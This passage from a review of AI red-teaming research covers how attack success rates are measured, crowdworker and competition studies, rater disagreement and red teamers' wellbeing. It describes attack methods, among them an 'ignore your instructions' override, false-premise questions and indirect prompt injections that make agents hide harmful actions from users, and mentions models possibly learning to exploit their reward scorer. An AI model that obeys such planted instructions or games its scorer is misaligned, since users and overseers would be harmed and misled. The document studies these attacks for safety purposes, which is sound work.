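| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
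| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, general and specific targets succeeded more often than intermediate ones, but the advantage of specific over intermediate targets comes entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as the target became more precise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers safeguards in well-guarded models. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, the success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with a general target and about 5% with the other two.

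The columns differed in subject as well as precision. For autonomy, the general version concerned people's ability to make their own decisions, while the intermediate version concerned copyright. Copyright may be easier or harder to attack than autonomy in general. With only one subtopic for each kind of harm, the experiment can't separate the effect of a more precise target from the effect of a different subject.

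Examples made the largest difference. Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1% compared with 18.7%. Short and long instructions had success rates of 18.0% and 19.2%, and medium-length ones only 14.9%. All these effects were statistically significant, though the effect for definitions was only just so (p = 0.042).

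The four properties together explained about 6% of the variation in the statistical model, so a developer can learn little from them about whether a single attack will work. Feffer and colleagues also compared the influence of the harm named in the instructions with that of the target model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, these changes would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

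The researchers conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target, but this holds only for the five targets in the main experiment, all models that anyone can download. When they added a leading commercial model, which resisted attacks much better, the figure for the choice of target rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. Even modest effects of instructions are still worth knowing about, because an organiser can change the instructions very easily.

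### Why examples and definitions are hard to assess

The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the precision of the target, but not the examples or definitions. For those, they only noted which of the five original briefings contained them. Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's had examples, and Meta's and the AI Security Institute's had definitions. Although the experiment ran thousands of attacks, its evidence on examples and definitions comes from comparing five texts that also differ in many other ways.

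Meta's briefing sets a 30-word limit and bans clearly offensive wording. Either rule could have led the attacker to write weaker attacks, and analysts might then have blamed the definitions for that weakness.

The results for length have a similar weakness. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a short briefing lets the attacker use its existing knowledge and a long one gives it material for a convincing pretext, while a medium one restricts it without helping enough. But one of the three medium-length briefings, Gray Swan's, was written for testing computer security. One rewritten version told the attacker to look for exposed files without copying them. The resulting attack was a request to check leaked code for security risks, which is hardly harmful.

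The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker. Success rates rose, and precision and length still had significant effects. The effects of examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182) were no longer significant. Both looked very strong when the researchers didn't adjust for differences between the five original briefings, but without that adjustment, the results could reflect other ways in which the briefings differ. The finding about definitions is therefore best treated as a hypothesis.

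If definitions do lower success, refusals may be one reason. Feffer and colleagues propose that an example gives the attacking model a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger the model's safety training. The attacker might then send milder requests, or copy words from the definition that the target would recognise. This attacker did sometimes refuse to cooperate, and the researchers had to switch off its step-by-step reasoning to stop the refusals. Definitions could also narrow the search, so that the attacker keeps trying the listed harms and overlooks easier ones.

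The experiment included no human red teamers, and these explanations lead to different predictions for people. A person trying to obtain a false refund promise has no safety training for a definition to trigger, so definitions might not reduce her success if refusals caused the drop. They might well reduce it if the cause was narrowing.

Definitions would also change how people rate their own results. The model that judged the attacks used the same scale throughout and did not see the definitions in the briefings, but a human red teamer who learns that "we will look into it" is not a promise will stop counting such replies as successes. Her more accurate count would lower her reported success rate even if the assistant behaved exactly as before.

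Wording probably affects people in some way. Feffer and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people decided differently when the same problem was described in different words. In research on creative tasks, the effect of telling people to be creative depended on the rest of the instructions. But language models can also react to meaningless changes in formatting that a person would probably ignore, so the size and even the direction of the effects in the simulation may not carry over to people. The researchers present the simulation as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for those studies.

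### Three briefings for one false promise

The airline's red teamer wants to find out whether the assistant will promise refunds on Light fares, which are non-refundable. Her briefing could follow the same three levels as the simulation.

| Level | Briefing | What she is likely to try |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Get the assistant to say something that could cost a passenger money. | Baggage fees, missed deadlines, seat charges and perhaps refunds |
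| Medium | Get the assistant to say something false about refunds. | Different fares, reasons for cancelling and deadlines |
| Precise | Get the assistant to promise a full refund on a Light fare to a passenger who missed the flight. | Many conversations about this one case |

With the vague briefing, she might discover that the assistant invents a fee for pushchairs, which nobody at the airline had thought to check, but she might never ask about refunds. With the medium briefing, she could find the opposite fault, in which the assistant tells passengers with refundable tickets that they will get nothing. The precise briefing rules out both discoveries, but it is the best way to learn how hard it is to get the assistant to make the promise and whether a repair has worked.

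Suppose she holds 40 conversations with the vague briefing and 40 with the precise one. The vague briefing produces 12 failures (30%), 11 about fees and one a refund promise. The precise briefing produces 6 failures (15%), all refund promises. The vague briefing has the higher success rate, but the engineers repairing the refund fault get only one useful transcript from it and six from the precise briefing. The simulation's success rates have the same problem, because an attacker with a general target could choose easier requests, and each success counted equally, whatever the harm.

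The airline could use the vague briefing first, then write a precise one for each serious fault it finds. The precise briefing could also define what counts as a promise. If that definition might discourage red teamers from trying unusual approaches, the airline can give it only to the people who judge the transcripts.

The airline should also keep the briefing with the results. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what instructions the red teamers received, and that organisers who cannot publish the exact text should at least describe it along the thirteen dimensions. If next year's red teamer gets the medium briefing and succeeds in 25% of her conversations, up from 15%, the airline will need both briefings to see that the rise may have nothing to do with the assistant.

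## Crowdworkers attacking chatbots at scale

A language model made all the attacks in Feffer and colleagues' experiment on instructions. The largest collections of attacks by people came at first from paid crowdworkers and, since 2023, have also come from participants in public competitions.

### Fooling a filter, then a chatbot

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a filter that sorts messages into offensive and safe. Workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries at each point. Against the original filter, they averaged 4.56 points. The researchers then retrained the filter on 1,000 of the messages that had fooled it and had workers attack it again. The average fell to 2.56, then to 1.6 after the filter was retrained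 again.

Ordinary offensive messages were much less useful for retraining than attacks. On a test made from all three rounds of attacks, a filter retrained on attacks scored 67.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed offences and false alarms. A filter retrained on the same number of offensive messages written without trying to fool a filter scored 41.8.

The improvement held only for the kind of attack workers had been making. When they could add a message to an existing conversation, their average rose again to 2.89, because an insult could now depend on earlier messages. One worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count" to someone who had just said they loved reading.

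In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack the chatbots themselves. Workers tried to provoke unsafe replies in conversations of about 14 messages and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the bots, so roughly a quarter of the bots' messages were offensive. A filter trained on these conversations protected chatbots better than existing filters.

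### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Both studies used attacks mainly as training data. Anthropic also wanted to measure how well its safeguards worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker talked with an AI assistant, usually for one to four exchanges, and tried to make it say something harmful. The instructions suggested some topics but did not define harm. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

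The researchers assigned workers at random to one of twelve models and did not tell them which. The models came in three sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The last three columns show how many attacks each model received.

| Type of model | Safeguard | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one sample conversation to make it chat | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
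| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | A prompted model writes 16 replies, and a scorer picks the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | Training rewards a prompted model for replies that the scorer rates highly | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The researchers trained the scorer, another language model, to predict which of two replies people would find less harmful. Its training data included workers' choices between replies by the largest prompted model, which is why workers attacked that model so often. The data also included separate choices about helpfulness, because a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help.

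Workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks. Nearly half of the attacks were on the largest prompted model, so the figure mostly reflects that model. Showing two replies at every turn also gave workers more chances to succeed. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, four exchanges would produce at least one harmful reply 34% of the time with one reply per turn and 57% of the time with two.

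People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated them on the same scale as the attackers. Fleiss's kappa among the four ratings was 0.32, though it counts a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 against a 4. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and without the attackers' own ratings it reached 0.55. At a kappa of 0.49, two raters who each counted 35 of 100 attacks as successful would have only about 23 of those successes in common.

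### One exercise, two conclusions about size

Ganguli and colleagues also ran the scorer on every reply and recorded the lowest score in each conversation. Their two measures led to different conclusions about whether larger models are harder to attack.

| Comparison | By workers' own ratings | By the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Larger RLHF models against smaller ones | No clear trend | Larger ones are harder to attack |
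| Larger models of the other types against smaller ones | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Prompted models against plain ones | Little difference | Little difference |
| Rejection sampling against the rest | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, though RLHF matches it at 52 billion parameters |

The paper's best-known finding, that RLHF models become harder to attack as they grow, therefore depends entirely on the scorer. But Anthropic had trained those models to get high marks from the same scorer, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose the airline trains its assistant with software that detects refund promises but does not recognise "you won't be out of pocket" as one. The assistant could learn to use that phrase. If the airline then tested the assistant with the same software, it would find no promises, even though passengers were still receiving them.

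This problem could also produce a trend with model size. A larger model is generally better at learning whatever its training rewards, including ways to exploit the scorer's errors. The researchers trained each RLHF model with a scorer of its own size. If they then used the largest scorer to evaluate all twelve models, only the largest RLHF model was evaluated by the same scorer it had trained with.

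The scorer had learned from people's choices, and on average it gave lower scores to conversations that workers considered more successful attacks, although scores varied widely at every rating. Workers were also inventing new attacks, so a model that had only learned good replies to old ones would probably have scored badly. The scores are therefore still decent evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but weak evidence that people would find the larger models' replies less harmful.

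Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences in workers' skill, the harmfulness of their plans or the platform that recruited them could explain the trend, but it remained. It also remained when they adjusted for workers' own ratings of success, so the scorer still tended to give the larger RLHF model a higher score when workers considered two attacks equally successful. The scores may reflect degrees of harm that a five-point rating misses. Larger models may also have learned to raise their scores in ways that made no difference to people, and the check doesn't show which explanation is right.

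Workers' ratings are not a reliable standard either. A worker who keeps getting refusals might count a mildly rude reply as a success, which would hide a real improvement. Independent reviewers could have helped settle this, but the 1,000 conversations they read were all with 52-billion-parameter models, so their ratings cannot show a trend with model size.

The evidence for rejection sampling is better, because it did better on both measures and the workers' ratings did not come from the scorer. But Ganguli and colleagues add that the rejection sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

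All twelve models are now several generations old, so their success rates are of historical interest. The problem with the scorer could still arise whenever developers test a model with the software they used to train it.

### Fifty busy workers and their templates

About 50 of the workers produced around 80% of the attacks. They averaged over 600 attacks each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. The 35% success rate therefore mainly reflects what these 50 people tried and how generously they rated themselves. It is also less precise than a rate based on the same number of independent attacks, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. If a worker who made 5% of all the attacks succeeded 90% of the time instead of 35%, the overall rate would rise by almost three percentage points.

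Workers also differed in skill. The researchers' statistical adjustment can account for that, but not for attacks that no worker thought of. For example, the models had learned partly from computer code, yet the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. Anthropic's own staff found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowd's data.

The way workers were paid made the lack of variety worse. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, however long they took, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Some wrote a template, a request with one or two words left open, and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low quality.

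Templates can raise or lower a success rate. Suppose the airline's red teamer, who got a refund promise in 6 of her 40 conversations, finds that one of her requests works every time. If she is paid per conversation, she might repeat it for 60 different destinations. Her success rate would rise from 15% to 66%, although she had found nothing new. If she instead repeated a request that always failed, the rate would drop to 6%. The airline could avoid this by paying her by the hour and counting how many distinct faults she finds.

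Some attacks reported as successful may not have caused the kind of failure the attacker wanted. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that sought people's private information. The models appeared to have invented some of the addresses they gave. A worker who believed such an address was real would report a privacy leak when the model had only hallucinated.

The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, which helps explain the interest in having language models write attacks.

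### Public competitions

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked eight language models in the Generative Red Team Challenge. The organisers reported 2,244 participants in a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to state false information or reveal a hidden credit card number.

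ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that participants submitted 2,702 attacks for judging. The judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty mathematics, 61% on false geography and 45% on false legal information. They accepted only 24% of attempts to make a chatbot call one group of people less valuable than another, and 20% of attempts to make it excuse human rights violations.

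These percentages don't measure how often attacks succeeded, because participants presumably submitted mostly conversations they thought had worked. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 17,469 conversations. Even if the judges had accepted every submission, the success rate per conversation would have been only about 15%, assuming one submission per conversation.

The exercise was probably more useful for showing which kinds of attack work. A well-known trick, telling the model to ignore its instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. Participants did better with questions that contained a false assumption. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot answered by describing Qatar's large iron ore reserves. An ordinary user could make the same false assumption by mistake and never learn that the answer was wrong.

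The results do not show which company's chatbot was safest, because the organisers did not label the data by company and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection.

Later public exercises had narrower aims. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON in 2024 in which participants reported flaws in a single model. In Singapore's challenge the same year, over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

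Two much larger competitions, both on Gray Swan's platform, targeted agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they had to get an AI medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Software judged the attacks first, and human experts handled appeals. Participants succeeded over 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes, awarded partly for the number of successes and partly for being first or fastest.

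The second competition is smaller but better documented. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had 464 people attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants planted instructions in material that the agent would read during a task, such as an email or a web page, rather than speaking to it directly. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, the action was marking an email about an important deadline as read so that the user would miss it.

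Participants tried 271,588 attacks, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The makers of both models have since released newer ones. This comparison is fairer than most because the organisers hid the models' names and similar numbers of people attacked most of them. Still, participants chose where to focus their effort, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

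Near-duplicates are another limitation. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but a template with one word changed would still count as a new attack. This probably matters because they found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the rates are averages over many attempts, including clumsy ones, and a more skilled crowd could well have succeeded more often. The researchers also point out that the rates don't estimate how often such attacks happen in real life.

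### What a success rate is a share of

The choice of unit, which turned the airline's 15% into less than 2%, matters just as much in the two agent competitions.

| Competition | Unit counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Each of about 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |
| 2025 | Each user session | 12.7% |
| 2025 | Each scenario, if at least one attack worked | 100% for every model |
| 2026 | Each of 271,588 attempts | 3.2% |
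| 2026 | Each of 67,634 attacks submitted for judging | 12.8% |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company whose agent handles medical records may care most about the 100%, since a single leak can be serious. The rate per attempt better indicates how much work an attacker needs to do. Most of the gap between the 12.7% from 2025 and the 3.2% from 2026 comes from the change of unit, so the two figures don't show that agents became four times safer.

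Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often make this kind of mistake. They discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The study had collected 392 replies to every harmful request for the 89% method and used the most promising one, but only a single reply for the 31% method. If each reply has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* independent tries is

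1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 1% and *n* is 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so a method that almost never works on a single try can appear to work almost every time.

Comparisons also fail when researchers have not settled what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test whether chatbots would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one request, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high attack success rate on such requests may only show that a chatbot answers reasonable questions.

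Even with the same unit and the same definition, a judge can make one system look safer than another by making different mistakes on each. Write *s* for the true success rate, *t* for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* for the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

*ts* + *f*(1 − *s*)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against both the old and the new version of the airline's assistant. On the old version's replies, the judge recognises 90% of real refund promises and wrongly flags 30% of other replies. The new version writes more vaguely, so the judge recognises only 76% of its promises but wrongly flags only 16% of its other replies. The judge is right 80% of the time on each version, yet the measured success rate falls from 60% to 46%, so the airline would wrongly conclude that the new version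 resists attacks better.

To correct for this, someone at the airline can check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, separately for each version, and estimate *t* and *f*. Subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *t* − *f* gives the true rate, which in this example is 50% for both versions. The correction depends on the accuracy of the hand-checked labels, and Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

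Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that does not try to measure anything. One transcript of the assistant promising a forbidden refund proves that the fault exists, whatever the attack's success rate.

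## Experiments on who attacks and who judges

Raters may disagree about whether an attack succeeded because a rule is vague, because someone read carelessly, or because the raters themselves differ. Suppose the airline's assistant tells a passenger in a wheelchair that the crew "are very patient with people like you". One rater sees clumsy reassurance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees an insult. The airline has to decide whose judgment counts, and whether wheelchair users should also be the ones who try to provoke such replies.

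Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, studied both questions at Google DeepMind.

### Instructions drawn at random

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model. Software generated the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters.

| Parameter | What it tells the red teamer |
|---|---|
| Rule | Which rule of the safety policy to make the model break |
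| Adversariality | How hard to push: low, medium or high |
| Use case | What to pretend to want, such as information or entertainment |
| Topic | To settle on a subject before starting |
| Demographic group | Whom the model should be made to demean: a race, a gender or a combination (only for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes) |

The red teamers chose their own topics, and the software picked the other values at random. Conversations averaged 16 turns and took about 12 minutes. Weidinger and colleagues paid people for their time, so unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, they could not gain by rushing.

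Randomizing the instructions makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, examples and definitions came with particular briefings, but here any race or gender could appear with any use case. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about any one race or gender. The combination of race and gender did matter, and exploratory tests suggested that the model treated some groups of non-white women worse than the separate results for race and gender would predict.

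Weidinger and colleagues also argue that detailed instructions need not narrow a search. They sorted samples of conversations from their own study (STAR), Anthropic's and the 2023 DEF CON challenge into 20 themes. They found that the three most common themes made up 56% of the STAR sample, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. By this rough measure, STAR was the most concentrated, which is unsurprising given that so many of its instructions named stereotypes or hate speech. Its advantage is that the organisers chose where the attacks would concentrate, whereas Anthropic's workers drifted towards crime and sexual stories without anyone asking them to.

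### Raters from the targeted group

If an attack targeted a demographic group, Weidinger and colleagues normally gave the conversation to raters from that group. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. For comparison, the researchers also had outsiders rate some of the attacks on demographic groups. The table shows how often each kind of rater judged that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

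| Rule | Raters from the targeted group | Outsiders | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in its text but 39% in its table of results. The table is more believable, because outsiders marked 41% of conversations under each rule separately. Even 39% is slightly odd, since a combined rate should not be lower than both of its parts. The gap between the two kinds of rater is therefore probably about five percentage points, not 15.

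The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Factors other than the raters' experience may explain some of it. Only 17% of the conversations were rated by both kinds of rater, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations. The instructions also told matched raters that people from a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which could have encouraged them to look harder for offence.

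The raters' written explanations suggest that the two kinds of rater also noticed different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to excuse a reply that contained a disclaimer. The wheelchair example would fit this pattern, since the assistant praises the crew and says nothing openly hostile.

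These results don't prove that members of the group judge more accurately, because there is no independent record of which replies were hateful. Weidinger and colleagues argue instead that the people a remark targets have the most legitimate say in whether it is offensive. Someone who thinks a safety rule should reflect the views of the whole public could accept all the figures and still reject matching.

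### Disagreement as noise or as information

Two raters per conversation are too few to show how opinion varies across a population. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining ratings, 33% were "unsafe", 6% "unsure" and the rest "safe".

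Google's safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Majority voting may explain part of the gap, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 remaining raters consider unsafe is still labelled "safe".

If 40% of people would find one of the airline's replies insulting, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will mark it about 35% of the time, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. A majority of 104 raters will almost never mark it. The larger panel gives a more consistent verdict, but the verdict alone doesn't show that two people in five objected.

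Disagreement is still worth resolving. The airline must decide whether to release its new assistant, and its engineers need to know which replies are faults to repair. Some disagreement also comes only from unclear instructions. Weidinger and colleagues' raters differed over whether a story about two Asian girls who overcome prejudice "promotes" the stereotypes it contains, and whether a disclaimer excuses a list of stereotypes. They also differed over whether bull riding is a dangerous activity, and whether the attacker is to blame when a model behaves well at first and gives in later. An organiser could settle most of these points with a sentence in the guidelines.

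Aroyo and colleagues hold that ideas of safety depend on people's backgrounds, so a single correct label hides real differences. They published every individual rating with details about the raters, so other researchers can combine the votes in different ways or study questions that can't be answered from majority labels alone. *SimBench* (2025), for example, tests how well language models simulate people's answers. It uses a second part of DICES, in which 173 people from India and the United States rated 990 conversations.

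This position faces a difficulty because error looks much like sincere disagreement, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet reliably separate the two. They removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, which is sensible, though someone who found nothing objectionable would also do the latter. Claims about groups also need care, because which group appears most consistent depends on the measure. Latino raters were the most consistent with each other by one measure of agreement, but white raters were by the share choosing the most popular answer.

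If the airline kept every vote, it would still need a rule for which replies to repair. It could repair any reply that at least a fifth of wheelchair users find insulting, for example, but someone would have to justify that fraction.

### What arbitration keeps

Weidinger and colleagues tried to get a usable verdict without discarding disagreement between raters. Two raters judge each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If their ratings are two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives their own rating and reasons. The dataset keeps all three ratings.

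| One rater | The other rater | Steps apart | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely broke the rule | Definitely didn't | 3 | Yes |
| Definitely broke the rule | Probably didn't | 2 | Yes |
| Probably broke the rule | Definitely didn't | 2 | Yes |
| Probably broke the rule | Probably didn't | 1 | No |

The raters in the last row give opposite answers, but nobody arbitrates between them. If the airline needed a yes or no for every conversation, it would have to send these cases to an arbitrator as well.

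Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to broken or not broken, similar to the agreement among Anthropic's reviewers. The judgements were evidently still difficult, despite careful instructions and matched raters.

Arbitration produces one reasoned verdict for a release decision, and it keeps the original ratings and, more usefully, the reasons for anyone who wants to study the disagreement. If two raters give the airline's reply opposite ratings, one may have misread it, the rule may be vague, or the raters may have different ideas of respect. Their explanations can show which of these is the cause, and each needs to be handled differently.

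Arbitration cannot show how many people would object, because it uses only two or three raters. It also doesn't reconcile the targeted group's views with those of outsiders, because both raters and the arbitrator normally come from that group. Weidinger and colleagues therefore decided whose view counts before anyone rated a conversation.

The arbitrators seem to have taken the job seriously, and they usually agreed in part with both raters. In one case, the model had named only conservatives when asked for controversial women. The arbitrator saw why one rater had objected, but thought the pattern was probably a coincidence and mostly sided with the other rater. This evidence comes from the arbitrators' explanations, and the study did not test whether a different arbitrator would have reached the same verdict. An arbitrator's rating is also not an independent third vote, because the arbitrator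 has already read the other two raters' arguments.

### Attackers from the targeted group

People often know the stereotypes about their own group better than outsiders do, so they might be better at provoking a model into repeating them. Weidinger and colleagues tested this by assigning half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders. Members made the model break the rule they were targeting in 26% of conversations, and outsiders in 29%. When the researchers counted a breach of any rule, members succeeded in 41% of conversations and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The members' attacks may still have been more realistic or exposed subtler stereotypes, which success rates don't measure.

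In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such attackers do and how it affects them. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard these universities as inferior, and their graduates can face discrimination in hiring and dating. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice.

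Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The 63% success rate is based entirely on their own ratings. Many participants counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. In STAR, outsiders objected more often than insiders when a model failed to challenge prejudice. That difference may therefore not hold in general.

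Participants clearly drew on personal experience. One, a private tutor, built an attack around how parents in a competitive neighbourhood might talk about a tutor from a regional university. Participants often struggled at first and improved quickly after one success. Several believed that an outsider could not have asked such pointed questions, but the study included no outsiders for comparison.

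Participants found the work demanding, rating their effort at 8.4 on average and the mental demand at 7.0 on scales from 1 to 10. Kim and colleagues also measured participants' feelings before and after the task. The last column gives the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Measure | After the task | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Higher | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Higher | 1.00 |
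| Awareness of stigma | Higher | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Lower | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | |

The rise in distress was large for a single session, while the drop in esteem for the group was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). Some participants took the chatbot's insults as the hidden opinion of society, because they knew it had learned from what people write. One said it felt as if the whole world were speaking to her. Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant never got the chatbot to say anything discriminatory, but still felt ashamed of repeatedly presenting himself as inferior while trying.

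Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. They described pride in a successful attack, a better understanding of how easily chatbots can be led, and satisfaction at protecting others like themselves. Many also felt relieved when an attack failed and the chatbot defended their group. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest recording good replies as achievements too, so that participants can succeed without being insulted.

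The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the distress came from attacking one's own group and how much from the task itself or from reading offensive text. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so unscreened participants might have fared worse.

There is therefore a stronger case for asking members of the targeted group to judge than for asking them to attack. In STAR, they marked more hate speech than outsiders did but did not attack more successfully, and attacking had measurable negative effects on Kim and colleagues' participants. The airline could have other people write most of the attacks aimed at wheelchair users, and ask wheelchair users to suggest situations that outsiders might not think of and to judge the results. However, judges also have to read insults, and neither study compared the effects of judging on people with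 those of attacking.

Companies may not consult the people they mean to protect. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who work on or around red teaming. Few had used research on users to decide which harms to look for, and the interviewees gave vague answers when asked whom their work protected.

### Harm to red teamers

Most red teamers do not attack their own group, but the work can still affect them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews and press accounts in which red teamers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Content moderators, who review what other people post, report similar problems. Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming carries an additional risk, because a red teamer has to imagine what a malicious person would want and help produce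 the harmful text.

Knowing that a victim is not real may only partly protect people from stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she did not exist. They reacted less strongly, but still reacted, when she communicated only by text.

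These accounts show that some red teamers suffer, but not how many. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label it or red-team models for a living, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming. Anthropic's crowdworkers reported positive feelings about the task, but they worked in short sessions and could choose their topics, so their experience may be a poor guide to that of someone who spends months trying to get a model to describe violence.

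Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people and report that organisations disproportionately assign the work to marginalised people, often with little support. The interviews suggest a pattern, but there are too few to show how common it is.

Organisers already use several protections. Weidinger and colleagues designed the task to include rest and ways to opt out. Kim and colleagues warned participants in advance, promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, watched for signs of distress, and ended with a breathing exercise, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. One participant stopped ten minutes early, and none reported lasting distress, though the researchers did not follow participants over time. Since everyone had the same protections, the study cannot show whether any of them helped.

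Pendse and colleagues borrow further ideas from other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a role, and a red teamer could do the same by keeping a separate account for attacks and talking with colleagues afterwards. Social workers avoid exhaustion by varying their cases, and a manager could similarly rotate red teamers between subjects. These proposals are reasonable, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red teamers.

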